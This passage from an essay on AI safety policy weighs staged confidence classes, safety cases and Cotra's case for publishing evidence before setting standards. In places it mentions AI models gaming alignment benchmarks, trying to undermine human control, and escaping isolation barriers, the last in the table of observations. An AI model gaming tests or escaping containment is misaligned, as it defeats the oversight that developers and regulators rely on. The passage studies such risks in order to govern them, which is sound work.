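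Regulators could grade confidence without using percentages. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber describe a notation that counts doubts, so that 7|9 means reviewers have resolved seven of the nine doubts they raised. This avoids false precision, but it gives every doubt equal weight, so a developer could improve its score by raising doubts that are easy to resolve.

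Numbers remain useful for choosing between precautions. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R* that allows for the argument being wrong:

$$R = P_{ok}R_{ok} + (1-P_{ok})R_{\neg ok}$$

Here *P*ₒₖ is the confidence in the argument, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if the argument is right, and *R*¬ₒₖ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose Heron's company is 95% confident in a rate of 1 in 10,000, and thinks the rate would be 1 in 100 if its argument failed. The overall rate is then about 1 in 1,700. Raising confidence to 99% improves this to about 1 in 5,000. Keeping confidence at 95% but adding a guard that limits the rate to 1 in 1,000 if the argument fails improves it to about 1 in 6,900. These inputs are invented, and a real company would also invent many of its own, but the comparison would still give its engineers a reason to build the guard first.

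### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

A better scheme could meet some of the objections so far. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether outsiders should concentrate on verification at all. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote it in a personal capacity in September. It does not discuss staged classes, but its argument applies to them.

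After the summer's incidents, people began discussing roles for third parties, such as verifying companies' promises to slow down, evaluating safety cases, and auditing compliance with safety policies. Cotra considers these roles valuable but thinks the discussion is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is "to put it generously, nascent". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to game them. Even a bound on the risk over the next few months is doubtful, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce much more dangerous systems.

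Part of the problem is the companies' claims, which Cotra finds too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Cotra eventually wants shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and between countries. But in Cotra's view, people can't sensibly discuss standards until they share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works. They first need far more concrete evidence, and of better quality. Companies should publish much of it. Third parties should also investigate, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding inventive ways to test them, which is closer to ordinary science than to checking a structured safety case.

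Investigators should then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Cotra calls this evidence transparency. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view on the hard questions of judgement. Cotra expects it to help in three ways:

- Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to copy it. Sharing such details privately is difficult, both legally and socially, and existing system cards and risk reports are often too vague.
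- Scientists outside the companies could take part in discussions about standards. They would share the harm from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees from going faster, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- People could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that transparency will be incomplete. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. Two months earlier, *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) had discussed a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research and then negotiate over anything that worried them. That proposal also puts the evidence before the rules.

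This is a strong argument against precise ceilings. If nobody knows how to measure a model's willingness to undermine control, a committee can't know whether a given set of tests justifies a ceiling of 80% or 30%. Setting requirements too early could also do harm, because developers would optimize for the tests the committee chose. Grading would take time away from investigation, since the same few people would have to do both. Heron needed at least seven gradings, and if each took four person-months, as the DeepMind review did, one model would take more than two years of a reviewer's time.

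The argument is weaker against evidence requirements. Companies have been free to publish detailed evidence and mostly haven't. A rule requiring developers to publish graded records of staff use before releasing a model to outside users would produce the kind of evidence Cotra wants. Some claims can also be verified now. Whether a test environment has an internet connection is a simple, precise question, yet several people got it wrong in 2026. Developers will keep deciding whether to train and release models, with or without a mature science, so somebody has to set the terms for those decisions.

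Following Cotra's argument would reduce the first version of a class scheme to little more than a list of what developers must publish at each phase, with confidence marked "unknown".

### What the safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the practice that made it work. This is nearly the opposite of Cotra's complaint that AI is too immature for structured verification. Researchers recommend safety cases because nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have used them successfully, but that success is no reason to recommend an AI version that leaves out the methods behind it.

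In established practice, engineers start by identifying hazards. They keep a log of them, remove what they can by design, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and name someone to accept the remaining risk. In much of the AI literature, the argument is essentially that testers found nothing wrong with the finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. They also criticize a published AI argument for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without reasoning to connect them.

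They don't address staged classes either, but their criticism offers support to both sides. It favours a scheme that begins before training and follows the model through its life. They also see promise in frontier AI standards modelled on safety integrity levels, despite engineers' long-standing reservations about those levels. But they oppose turning safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to let developers argue for safety in whatever way suits their system. A fixed list of evidence for each class would be a step towards such a standard. Carmakers work to the integrity levels in ISO 26262 and still write safety cases, which suggests that the two can coexist. A list that named the kinds of evidence and left the argument to the developer would meet much of the objection.

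Two points made by Feakins and colleagues expose faults in the illustrative scheme. The first concerns the risk case that outsiders would write. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Safety engineers disagree about this, however, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend explicit counter-cases, which are much the same thing. The second fault is harder to excuse. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organization around it. Under the scheme, outside auditors first examine the organization for Class C, when staff are already using the model, but part of that audit should come before training.

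The argument about borrowing also applies to cost classes. A scheme for AI could easily copy the five grades and the table of ranges, but the useful part is the comparison of old estimates with finished projects. To make that comparison, the scheme would also have to collect outcomes.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a safety case. They concede that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. On this point they are closer to Cotra than they first appear, because both want developers to investigate the risks before writing the document that reports the findings.

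### Observations that should change minds

Most of these disagreements are about facts that nobody has collected yet, so reasonable people on either side should be able to say in advance which findings would change their minds.

| Disagreement | Should move a supporter of classes | Should move an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Can isolation support high confidence before anyone understands the model? | A new model escapes through a barrier that the previous best model and outside experts had failed to breach | Several generations of models fail to breach the same barrier, with outsiders running the attacks |
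| Does evidence carry over between versions? | Rates of harmful actions often jump tenfold after an update | Rates rarely change by more than a factor of two |
| Can anyone calibrate the lower ceilings? | Far fewer than 80% of the claims made at 80% turn out true, and tightening the ceiling doesn't help | Claims hold about as often as developers said they would, for two years running |
| Does grading produce evidence or paperwork? | Documents grow longer, but outside scientists still can't form their own view | Developers run and publish experiments that they would otherwise have skipped |
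| Will a class become a badge? | Reviewers refuse nobody in the first twenty applications | Reviewers refuse or lower classes, and companies delay releases as a result |

The second row is the easiest to fill in, because developers already hold the records. The first row matters most for dangerous models. In that row, one escape shows that a barrier failed, but a run of failed attacks does not show what the next model could do, so an opponent of staged classes could reasonably remain unconvinced after three generations of models.

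Testing the fourth row would require a trial. Two developers could prepare cases for similar models, one under a class scheme and one under a simple duty to publish, and outside scientists could then try to estimate the risk from each set of documents. If the scientists agreed more closely and found more errors using the documents produced under the duty to publish, Cotra's order would look right. A trial with one pair of companies would be weak evidence, because companies differ in many other ways, but it would be more evidence than anyone has now.

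People would still disagree about delay whatever these observations showed. Someone who thinks that delaying a careful developer helps a careless competitor will want fewer gates than someone who thinks competitors would face the same gates. Which of them is right depends less on how the classes are designed than on whether governments apply them to every developer.
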